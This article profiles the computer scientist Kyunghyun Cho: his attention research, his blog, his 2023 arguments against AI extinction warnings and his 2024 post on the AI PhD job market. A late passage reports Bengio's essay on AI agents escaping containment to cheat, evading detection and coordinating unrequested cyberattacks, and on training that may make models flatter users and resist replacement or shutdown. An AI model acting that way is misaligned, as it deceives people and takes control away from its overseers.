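# Kyunghyun Cho's blog and public views on AI hype, research culture and AI risk

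## Who Kyunghyun Cho is, what the blog contains, and the 2023 debate it met

Kyunghyun Cho is a South Korean and American computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who works on machine learning, the study of programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. His best-known work is a 2014 paper on machine translation that introduced attention, a technique central to today's large language models (neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language). Cho also writes a personal blog. In 2023 he became a public critic of warnings that AI could cause human extinction, though most of that criticism appeared outside the blog.

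### Career

After a first degree at KAIST, a science and engineering university in South Korea, Cho moved to Aalto University in Finland. He received a master's degree there in April 2011 and a doctorate in April 2014, according to *Office Hours* (2023), a page of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). He defended his thesis on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, on 21 March 2014. By then he had spent six months in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory at the University of Montreal, and he returned as a postdoctoral researcher until the summer of 2015. Bengio is one of the founders of deep learning, and in 2023 he signed both of the public warnings discussed later in this section.

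Cho later recalled that in the early summer of 2014 he was struggling to build a translation system that could handle long sentences. In the neural systems of the time, one network read the whole source sentence and encoded it as a single vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, from which a second network wrote the translation. The vector was the same size for a fifty-word sentence as for a five-word one, and quality fell as sentences grew. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio removed this limit in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Their system keeps a separate vector $h_j$ for each source word. Before it writes output word $i$, a small network scores how relevant each source word is to the translation so far, whose state is $s_{i-1}$: $e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j)$. The system turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, $\alpha_{ij}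 = \exp(e_{ij}) / \sum_k \exp(e_{ik})$, and uses the weighted average $c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$ to represent the source when writing that word. When it is about to write the French verb, it can put most of the weight on the English verb, wherever that verb is in the sentence. The system learns the scoring, along with everything else, from pairs of translated sentences without labels showing which words correspond. On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to fifty words, the score on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) rose from 17.82 to 26.75.

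Three years later, researchers at Google built the transformer, which drops the word-by-word reading and relies on attention throughout. Large language models are based on it. That is why people listen to a co-author of a translation paper when he talks about the future of AI, though the paper is not evidence about that future.

Cho moved to New York at the end of August 2015 to teach at NYU, where he received tenure in 2019. From June 2017 to May 2020 he was also a research scientist at Facebook AI Research. Early in 2021 he co-founded Prescient Design, which Genentech, a biotechnology company in the Roche group, bought late that year, according to the Super Data Science Podcast's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI*. Cho described the aim at the time as designing proteins from scratch, with a laboratory to make and test the software's designs. He stayed until January 2026.

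Cho has also helped run the field's peer review. ICLR's speaker biography, *Kyunghyun Cho*, lists him as a program chair of ICLR in 2020 and of two other leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in 2022, and as a founding editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In 2025 he became Glen de Vries Professor of Health Statistics at NYU. He and Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning, also direct the Global AI Frontier Lab, which NYU set up with South Korea's science ministry.

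The people on both sides of the 2023 debate had long been colleagues. In 2015, Cho organised a deep learning workshop with Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, was a panelist. Eight years later, Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis signed the extinction warning, while LeCun rejected it.

### The blog

The blog goes back at least to early 2014, when Cho used it for notices, such as being back in Finland and welcoming visitors to the office. It now has eighteen index pages of up to five posts each, for a total of a little under ninety posts, or roughly seven a year. The sidebar of Cho's *Publications* page sorts them into News, Personal, Research and Uncategorized. Opinion posts are mostly under Personal, alongside announcements of donations and scholarships.

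Cho used ordinary capitalization in his early posts. Since about 2019 he has written mostly in lower case and often made fun of himself. He opens one technical note "extremely embarrassed" that he had never heard of expectile regression, a statistical method that a machine learning professor ought to know. In the title of another, he admits that he "unnecessarily" reinvented a known model, after ChatGPT had misled him for about two weeks. In a third, he confesses to weak faith in "our lord Gradient Descent", the standard procedure for training neural networks, and tests it on a toy robot that has to plan a path. His biography on the Khipu conference site, *Kyunghyun Cho*, ends with the admission that he "almost always fails" to balance research and life.

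Opinion is a minor part of the blog. Of the 21 posts from the spring of 2023 to *Drug Discovery may be in the Cold War Era* in 2025, 13 are technical notes and four are news or personal items. Cho argues a view about science or society in at most four: a proposal for a permanent clinical trial covering a whole society, a piece on the anxieties of doctoral students, the drug discovery post itself and, if it counts, a review of Neil Lawrence's book *The Atomic Human*.

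Older posts have a similar mix. In 2019 Cho wrote about taking part in a student debate on self-driving cars, and in 2022 he posted his opening speech against the motion that engineering, not science, would drive most progress towards AI. He explained in *My opening statement at the ICML 2022 Debate* that the organisers had assigned him that side, so the speech is poor evidence of what he believed.

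When Cho does take up a public argument about AI on his blog, he tends to turn it into a technical question. Early in 2023 the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, after the image format that saves space by discarding fine detail. In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, Cho accepted the comparison. He describes a compressor as replacing one probability distribution (which images or texts are likely) with a similar one that takes far less room to describe. The copy can go wrong by losing something that was likely in the original, or by making something likely that was not. The second error is a defect in a photograph, but people want it in a language model because it lets the model generalize, giving high probability to sensible sentences that appear nowhere in the training text. Cho concludes that both are lossy compression and that the important question is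 which ingredients of the training make the loss useful.

This is a neat answer, though part of it follows from the definitions. Cho treats the training set as the original, so any new sentence counts as loss, whether it is good or bad. Chiang worried that the new sentences can be false while looking like a faithful copy, and the post does little to resolve that worry.

Cho did something similar in *Defining emergence*, just after the ICLR conference in Kigali in early May 2023. "Emergence" was then the word for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. It mattered to the argument about risk because developers cannot easily prepare for an ability they did not foresee. Jason Wei and colleagues had catalogued such jumps in 2022. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of them come from how researchers score models, because a test that gives credit only for a perfect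 answer can show a sudden jump where a finer measure shows steady improvement. Cho pointed readers to both papers but wanted to define the term rather than discuss either one, because the topic attracts "a weird set of people arguing for weird things".

The post closest to AI policy is probably Cho's *A short thought on watermarking*, about hidden marks that would let people detect whether a model or an artist made a piece of content. None of the posts listed from 2022 to the 2025 drug discovery piece is about extinction risk, judging by titles and opening lines, and neither is *Leaving Prescient Design/Genentech/Roche* (Cho, 2026), the January 2026 note announcing his departure. While the extinction warnings were appearing in 2023, Cho wrote about emergence and then expectile regression, and then posted a report on charitable giving. He gave his views on extinction in a 2023 interview with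 the technology news site VentureBeat.

Cho often argues on social media first, and only some of it reaches the blog, so the gap should not be read as indifference. In *Social impacts & bias of AI*, Cho (2020) explained that he had often "ranted" online about Korean news coverage of AI, and wrote the post after hearing that ranting did not tell people the reasons. His reply to Chiang began as a few tweets. He copied a Facebook post about teaching during the pandemic onto the blog to leave a record, and did the same with his farewell to Genentech. The blog is therefore a fair guide to what Cho thought worth working out at length, but an incomplete record of what he has said in public.

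### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The speed of the change brought an older worry into the newspapers, that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or use it to do enormous harm. AGI is a hypothetical or future AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Those who study these dangers class them as existential risks, meaning risks of an event that kills all people or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that could never end.

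Much of the money for work on this risk came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its early causes included malaria nets and other cheap ways to save lives in poor countries. Many of its members then reasoned that a catastrophe that wiped out humanity would also prevent all the generations that might have followed, so even a small reduction in its probability could do more good than almost anything else a donor could fund. This conclusion depends heavily on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist, and on probabilities that nobody can measure well. By 2023 the movement was a large funder of AI safety work, and critics thought it was drawing attention away from harms already happening.

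On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. Bengio signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The letter eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no leading laboratory paused.

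Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on an earlier critique of language models objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed the pause because they thought it would hold back useful research. At the start of May, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and became the most famous person warning of them.

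Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May. Altman asked for regulation: a new agency that would license models above some threshold of capability and could take the license away, safety tests (for instance, of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers), and audits by outsiders. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI over rules for the technology itself. The third witness was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at NYU and a persistent critic of deep learning, who wanted a safety review before release, much as for new drugs. (Cho had written a short note on Marcus's book *Rebooting AI*, co-authored with Ernest Davis, to balance what he saw as one-sided praise.)

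Extinction hardly came up at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, read out an old line of Altman's calling superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs. Altman talked about jobs, and did not state his worst fear, that the industry would do significant harm to the world, until Marcus pointed out that he hadn't answered the question. Critics of the licensing idea noted that it would burden new competitors more than OpenAI. Altman replied that the threshold should be high enough to exempt small companies.

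The *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. It came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. Its one 22-word sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. This time the laboratory heads Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, along with Hinton, Bengio and several hundred others.

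Signing required much less of the signatories than the pause would have. They did not ask anyone to stop training a model, and they gave neither a probability of extinction nor an account of how it would happen. The Center had kept the text short so that experts would find it easier to voice a concern that many had been reluctant to raise in public. But the brevity also left sceptics little to respond to beyond the statement's ranking of the risk and a list of eminent names.

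## 2023: the case against extinction warnings

In June 2023, VentureBeat published an interview with Cho about the recent *Statement on AI Risk* and the Senate hearing. Cho said a rogue AI could "of course" be dangerous, like nuclear weapons and climate change, but he disliked how much attention the danger was getting, whose names headed the letters, and who was paying for them. He made five arguments, quickly and in conversation, and some are much better than others.

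### Crowding out present harms and benefits

Cho complained that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He had read the whole transcript of the hearing and found no proposal for dealing with the harms AI was already causing, or for spreading its benefits. Senator Lindsey Graham had raised the military use of AI, and Altman had no suggestions for regulating it. Nobody had discussed using AI to make health care better and fairer.

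The hearing is an awkward example, because extinction hardly came up and the witnesses did bring proposals. If the senators neglected medicine, fear of extinction was probably not the reason.

The general claim is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a possible catastrophe. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, or how much it would matter. Only the last experiment asked for all three ratings.

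The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms too. The second experiment had one result consistent with Cho's view, in which the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it.

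So ordinary readers do not seem to have a fixed amount of worry. But time in a Senate hearing is limited, and having people read five headlines once cannot show what legislators put on the agenda or what foundations fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating these models as human-like, makes the same distinction between individual and institutional attention.

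The evidence about institutions is weaker. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but anyone can check these examples. They show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some choices involve trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to keep a more advanced system under control.

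Cho's first argument is therefore probably wrong about the public and unproven about governments, but it has lasted. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) also recommends putting more urgent harms first because researchers' resources are limited. But the urgency of extinction risk depends partly on its likelihood, which Cho doubted science could settle.

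### Subjective forecasts

Cho said that anyone judging the future of AI chooses a probability distribution over possible outcomes and a utility function, which puts a value on each outcome. He said that neither choice is like the hard sciences and that "there is always subjectivity there". He thought it "perfectly fine" for people to differ.

Estimates of the risk of extinction differ. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction as 10% to 20%, and that of Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, as more than 10% within a decade. The mathematician Klainerman lists higher figures in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026): about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation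 or coordinated slowdown. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

A decision still has to come from somewhere. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a loss of 1,000 units. If the chance of the loss is $p$, the precaution saves on average

$$0.5 \times p \times 1000 = 500p.$$

A person who puts $p$ at 1 in 10,000 should refuse the precaution, because it uses 1 unit to save an expected 0.05. At 5% it saves an expected 25 units and is well worth taking. The two sides balance when $500p = 1$, which makes $p$ 0.2%. Hinton's and Irving's estimates differ greatly, but both are far above 0.2%, so both should take the precaution. Anyone who refuses is in effect betting that $p$ is below 0.2%.

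The utility function matters just as much. If the loss includes everyone who might have lived later and is set at a million units, the break-even probability falls to 0.0002%, and even someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 should take the precaution. The assumption that the precaution halves the risk is also a guess. With the original, smaller loss, removing only a hundredth of a 5% risk would save half a unit, too little to justify the precaution. This third guess may be the weakest in practice, since nobody knows how much danger a six-month pause would have removed.

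The philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends the reasoning behind the example in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He draws a comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. NASA had no large set of trials to settle the matter but still had to decide whether to launch. Bengio gave a similar answer in the autumn of 2023 to the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. He said he had "no choice but to speculate" and saw regulation as a kind of insurance policy.

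A well-known danger of this reasoning is that, if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities people give for AI are very far from tiny. His answer relies on the estimates Cho distrusts, but it does not need them to be accurate. In the example with the 1,000-unit loss, the precaution would still break even if an estimate of 5% were 25 times too high.

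### Hero scientists

Cho said he had "immense respect" for Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. He objected to what he called the hero scientist narrative, which presents science as the work of a few great individuals and gives their opinions special weight. He said that no scientist has ever stayed in a laboratory for twenty years and come out with AGI, and that thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, have built the field over decades. He thought there was a reason Hinton and Bengio were always at the top of the letters. He used to regard hero stories as harmless fun, but the events of 2023 changed his mind.

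This is hard to dispute as history, and Cho's own career supports it. Three people wrote the attention paper, and others turned the idea into the transformer. But the number of people who built a technology is weak evidence of whether it is dangerous. A technology built by many people may even be harder to make safe. Swoboda and colleagues describe a case in which researchers work separately, none of them doing anything alarming, and the danger appears only when somebody combines their results.

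The argument does affect how much weight to give the May 2023 statement, which rested largely on its signatures. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but LeCun rejects the other two's warnings. As Swoboda and colleagues observe, at least one set of leading experts must be badly wrong, and we can't judge which by their fame. Price would still listen to the worried ones, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly investigating one. That seems a good reason to investigate, but it is a much weaker reason to accept any particular remedy that Hinton or Bengio favours.

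### Effective altruism and the "fringe"

VentureBeat's interviewer noted that the Center for AI Safety gets more than 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Cho said effective altruism was "driving the whole thing" around AGI and existential risk, and that too many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex". He agreed with Sara Hooker of the research laboratory Cohere for AI that these people were loud but "still a fringe group", even within machine learning.

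The funding behind extinction warnings is a reason to check them more carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are false. In a discussion that AIhub (2023) published that July, Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, said the two public letters looked to him exactly like politicians' fundraising letters, since both came from organisations whose donors worry about existential threats. He still thought Hinton and Bengio were sincere, and that others might be exploiting them. Money from worried donors can determine which risks researchers study and which ones reach the newspapers, which supports Cho's complaint about the agenda.

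Whether concern about extinction is "fringe" depends on how many researchers share it, and two large surveys bear on that. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had recently published in one of six leading venues. They gave different groups one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% for two of the versions and 10% for the one that mentioned people being unable to control advanced AI. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even so, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

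Only 15% of those invited took part, and the questions annoyed some researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Dietterich, who declined because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Critics also noted that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received effective altruist money. Katja Grace, who led it, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median of 5%. This is a good defence against the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it also means that much of the 5% comes from people who had hardly considered the question.

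*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. It received 4,260 usable responses. Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, and another 4.0% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems share human values and stay under human direction. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and hype (5.1%) were all more common than either. The response rate was lower than in the other survey, at 7.6% by the paper's own count and 4% by Grace's.

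The surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news. Few AI researchers rank extinction first, so Cho was right that the people campaigning about it are a small minority of the field. But at least half of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed put the chance at 5% or more, so in that sense the worry is not fringe.

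### "Not well-calibrated"

Cho said no when asked whether he would write a letter of his own. He thought it would be ridiculous to sign a declaration that no rogue AI will ever turn everyone into paperclips (the stock example of a machine that pursues a trivial goal with terrible results). He also did not usually tell people how risky he thought AI was, because he was one individual and, he said, "my authority is not well-calibrated". Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, which nobody can check for human extinction.

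AI researchers have done badly on some other forecasts that can be checked. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. By October 2026 OpenAI had released a collection of AI-produced mathematics, and Klainerman cites a *Le Monde* headline quoting a mathematician's lament that "they have annihilated my field of research". Cho was right to be wary of experts' predictions, including his own. But the experts had underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is hardly a reason to worry less about more capable systems.

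Cho's modesty about forecasting conflicts with some of what he said. He complained that the public hears that AI will either kill us all or cure everything, and that "both of those are incorrect". Taken literally, that is a confident forecast, and he had just explained why he would not sign one. He may only have meant that neither outcome is certain. His first argument, that extinction gets too much attention, is harder to defend because it requires some idea of how much attention extinction deserves, and he would not give a probability. This objection does not affect his points about heroes and funders, which need no forecast.

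Cho could have avoided the problem by making a narrower version of the first argument, that even if the danger is real, the signatories of the May statement had offered no way to reduce it, while people working on present problems could point to results. His next remarks in the interview come close to this. He wanted schools to teach the basic ideas of AI, and the public to see a steady stream of "little wins". He tried to show his students work that had small but tangible benefits, and was spending half his time on drug design at Genentech for that reason.

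### Reception and the dispute in 2026

The published reactions were mostly friendly. In AIhub's discussion, Sanmay Das of George Mason University called Cho "sensible" and took up the point that researchers will always disagree. Das did not think AI was an existential risk on the scale of nuclear war, but admitted that he questioned himself when people he greatly respected said otherwise. Techzine's *Prominent researcher downplays AI fears* summarized Cho's views approvingly and added the argument that fear feeds hype and so raises the market value of AI companies. Those who replied from the other side, such as Price and Bengio, addressed the arguments in general and did not name Cho.

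Cho does not appear to have discussed extinction again in the English-language press since 2024, though he may have done so in Korean. His complaints in July 2026 were about AI researchers' attitude to other fields.

Bengio, Cho's former supervisor, has continued to argue his case and now has more evidence to cite. On 11 September 2026 he published *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, an essay on incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He traces this behaviour to training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Developers then train them by trial and error, rewarding correct answers, completed tasks and behaviour that human raters approve of. A system that is good at earning approval may learn to flatter, and one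 that is good at reaching goals may learn to stay switched on and gain control, because staying on and having control help with almost any goal.

Bengio presents these as hypotheses, and they do not establish that extinction is likely, but they make Cho's division between present and future harms harder to maintain. If the same training produces a chatbot that flatters a disturbed user and an agent that resists replacement, work on one problem may help with the other. The essay also does not depend on Bengio's fame, since readers can judge the mechanism for themselves.

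Others have become more alarmed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected the technology to arrive fairly gradually and be made safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Forbes Australia reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and Hinton said we do not know how to keep a superintelligence under control.

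Congress now has far more detailed proposals than the senators heard in 2023. In early December 2026 Transformer, a news site about AI policy, described three, none of them yet law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have the government evaluate advanced models, and let it block dangerous ones. One would also make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to third parties. The proposals are concrete, as Cho had wanted, but they mainly target the most advanced models, while he had asked for rules on military AI and ideas for fairer health care.

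## December 2024: why AI doctoral students felt let down by the job market

The 2024 NeurIPS conference ended in Vancouver on 15 December, eighteen months after Cho's VentureBeat interview. One participant quoted in AIhub's *#NeurIPS social media round-up part 2* (2024) put attendance at more than 16,000. Soon after the conference, Cho (2024) wrote in *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS’24* that many of the senior doctoral students and postdocs there, some of them his own, were anxious and confused about finding work. He called the post a stream of thoughts, and its only figure for the job market is an estimate of pay. But it sets out a clear chain of causes, and a good part of it can now be checked against records.

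### The boom

Around 2010 deep learning began to beat older methods, first at speech recognition and then at object recognition and translation. Few people knew how to do it, because university courses barely mentioned neural networks and only a handful of laboratories took them seriously. By 2014 every major company wanted to be ready for what was coming, so they competed to hire those laboratories' graduates and professors. This pushed up pay and made it harder for universities to hire people who could teach the subject, which kept graduates scarce. Cho was one of the very few who earned a doctorate on neural networks between 2010 and 2015 and then took a tenure-track post.

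Companies hired many of these researchers before there was any product for them to work on. They could choose their own topics and publish what they liked, without teaching or writing grant proposals, and Cho estimates that they earned 2 to 5 times an academic salary. He suspects that students noticed, because applications to doctoral programmes poured in. The number of supervisors limits the number of places, but by 2016 many professors had switched their laboratories to deep learning and were taking on students fast.

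His estimate of pay is about right for top researchers but too high for most. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in academia (in 2015 dollars), a ratio of 1.7. Women averaged $113,000 and $77,000, a ratio of 1.5. Among the top 1% of earners in 2021, the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, a ratio of about five. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, so it includes many ordinary jobs as well as the research laboratories Cho had in mind. His range is plausible for those laboratories but too high to expect from an AI doctorate in general.

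The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose from 123 in 2015 to 442 in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Most of the rise came after 2020, which is consistent with laboratories expanding around 2016, given how long a doctorate takes. Cho offers only a suspicion about why the students enrolled.

### Why it ended

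Companies were paying to prepare for the revolution, so it had to stay a few years away, or, as Cho put it, "in five years every year". But Cho says the new students were more brilliant and more driven than his own lucky generation, and their work soon turned into products, above all chatbots built on large language models. He blames the students' disappointment with the job market on productization, which means turning a research result into a standardized, maintained product that earns revenue.

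A doctorate trains people to have a new idea, test it, publish it and move on, but a product needs ongoing support and small, dependable improvements made by an agreed process. Once that process is in place, a company needs far fewer people with doctoral training.

Revenue also gives a company a basis for telling its researchers what to work on, which it largely lacks when it has nothing to sell. Once the company sees a path to income, it can also see the cost of research on anything else, so most researchers have to justify their salaries by helping with the product, and only a few remain free to choose what they work on.

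Meanwhile, universities had caught up with demand by teaching bachelor's and master's students to train, test and deploy these models. Companies could hire people who were useful immediately and, Cho added, "less egotistical on average" than PhDs. Students who had enrolled five years earlier, expecting well-paid jobs with the freedom to work in almost any branch of machine learning, found employers asking for a track record in language models. He thought some of them felt betrayed and that their anxiety was justified.

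Cho insisted that other kinds of research were still important and in demand. Prescient Design, his own employer, was hiring specialists in computer vision, causal machine learning and uncertainty quantification (measuring how far to trust a model's predictions), but it is only one employer. He could think of no way to relieve the students' frustration, and ended the post by admitting that he might have "greatly but unintentionally contributed" to it and apologizing.

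### First jobs

If companies had lost interest in PhDs, fewer new PhDs should be joining them. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers North American departments that grant doctorates in computing, and Stanford HAI uses earlier rounds for its figures on AI specialists.

| Year | AI PhDs into industry | AI PhDs into academia | Industry share, AI | Industry share, all computing |
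|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% | 63.1% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 72% | 60.0% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% | 54.8% |
| 2025 | not available | not available | not available | 61.4% |

The AI figures are shares of graduates who went into industry, academia or government. The figures for all computing cover 63 departments that reported every year, and are shares of their US graduates with known outcomes.

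Companies kept hiring about 280 new AI PhDs a year while the number graduating rose by 22%, and most of the extra graduates went to universities. If industry had hired the same share of graduates as in 2022, it would have taken about 342 in 2024 instead of 288. A student finishing in 2024 therefore probably faced a tighter market than one finishing two years earlier, as Cho had heard. But his claim that these changes "completely shatter" the old pipeline is too strong, because almost two-thirds of AI PhDs still went to industry.

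Stanford HAI treats the shift as a challenge to the idea of a brain drain from universities. The counts do not record whether graduates chose academia or settled for it. Some academic jobs are temporary postdoctoral posts, and postdocs were among the people Cho described as anxious.

2024 may also have been the low point. The industry share recovered in 2025, even though the 63 departments awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates, 16% more than the year before. Across all the US departments that replied, the Computing Research Association found only 11 unemployed among 1,515 graduates with known outcomes, though another 578 had unknown outcomes. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), published six months after Cho's post, described most doctoral students in AI-relevant fields as having their pick of jobs in universities, technology and finance.

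Timing explains some of the mismatch. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) notes that demand for particular subfields shifts faster than universities can respond, because a doctorate takes five to eight years. Productization did not put applicants off. In the association's 63 departments, doctoral applications rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, but new computer science enrolments fell by 15% in 2025. Cho was right that the number of applicants does not determine the number of students.

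### Research freedom

These figures don't separate PhDs in industry who choose their own questions from those who tune a chatbot, so they cannot be used to test the claim about freedom. Other insiders have made the same claim. Bau (2025), an academic who had worked in industry for 20 years, wrote that the big laboratories had "turned on a dime", and that researchers who had been free to talk, collaborate and choose their direction now had to keep secrets and work on whatever directly creates economic value. Bau saw nothing wrong with this, since creating economic value is the purpose of a company.

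The earlier freedom to publish in industry may have been rarer than students believed. Some laboratories let researchers publish what they liked, but most of those who moved from universities were probably doing something else. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65% fewer papers a year on average and obtained far more patents. Their earnings data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

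Cho's explanation also leaves out the wider economy. Brian Lee, who worked at Google Brain, the company's open-ended AI laboratory, wrote *Why did Google Brain exist?* (Modern Descartes, 2023) in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared. In it he asked whether the reasons for such a laboratory still held in the economic conditions at the time. Google laid Lee off the following January and merged Brain with DeepMind in April. A company that needs to save money may well start by cutting researchers who bring in no revenue, even if it has no AI product to sell. Productization and a general cutback would both lead to fewer open-ended research jobs, and the first-job data can't distinguish between them.

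### Cheaper competition, from people and from AI

Cho was right that many more people now learn the basic skills. According to Stanford HAI, the number of US master's graduates in fields related to AI software rose by 82% between 2022 and 2024, to about 95,000, compared with about 6,000 doctorates. The category is broad and includes computer programming and applied mathematics. But neither these figures nor the Taulbee survey shows companies hiring master's graduates for jobs that once went to PhDs, so the only evidence for that is Cho's observation.

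AI has since become a competitor for jobs. Fortune reported in 2025 that language models were writing large portions of the code at companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Standardized, incremental work is the easiest to automate, so the bachelor's and master's graduates whom Cho saw overtaking PhDs may be the first to lose out. In *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*, Wilkins (2026) reports a sharp fall in New York City job postings for new computer science graduates, but the cause is still disputed. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) finds stronger evidence that AI plays a part but also points to a correction in technology hiring, while TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) covers research that finds no such effect yet.

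AI could help or hurt PhDs' job prospects. If it does the routine engineering, people will spend more of their time deciding what to study and judging the results, and a doctorate is good training for both. But AI also does a growing share of the laboratories' research. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes technology firms paying extremely high salaries to a few people while betting that AI will replace many entry-level and mid-level engineers. This focus on a few people resembles the hero scientist narrative.

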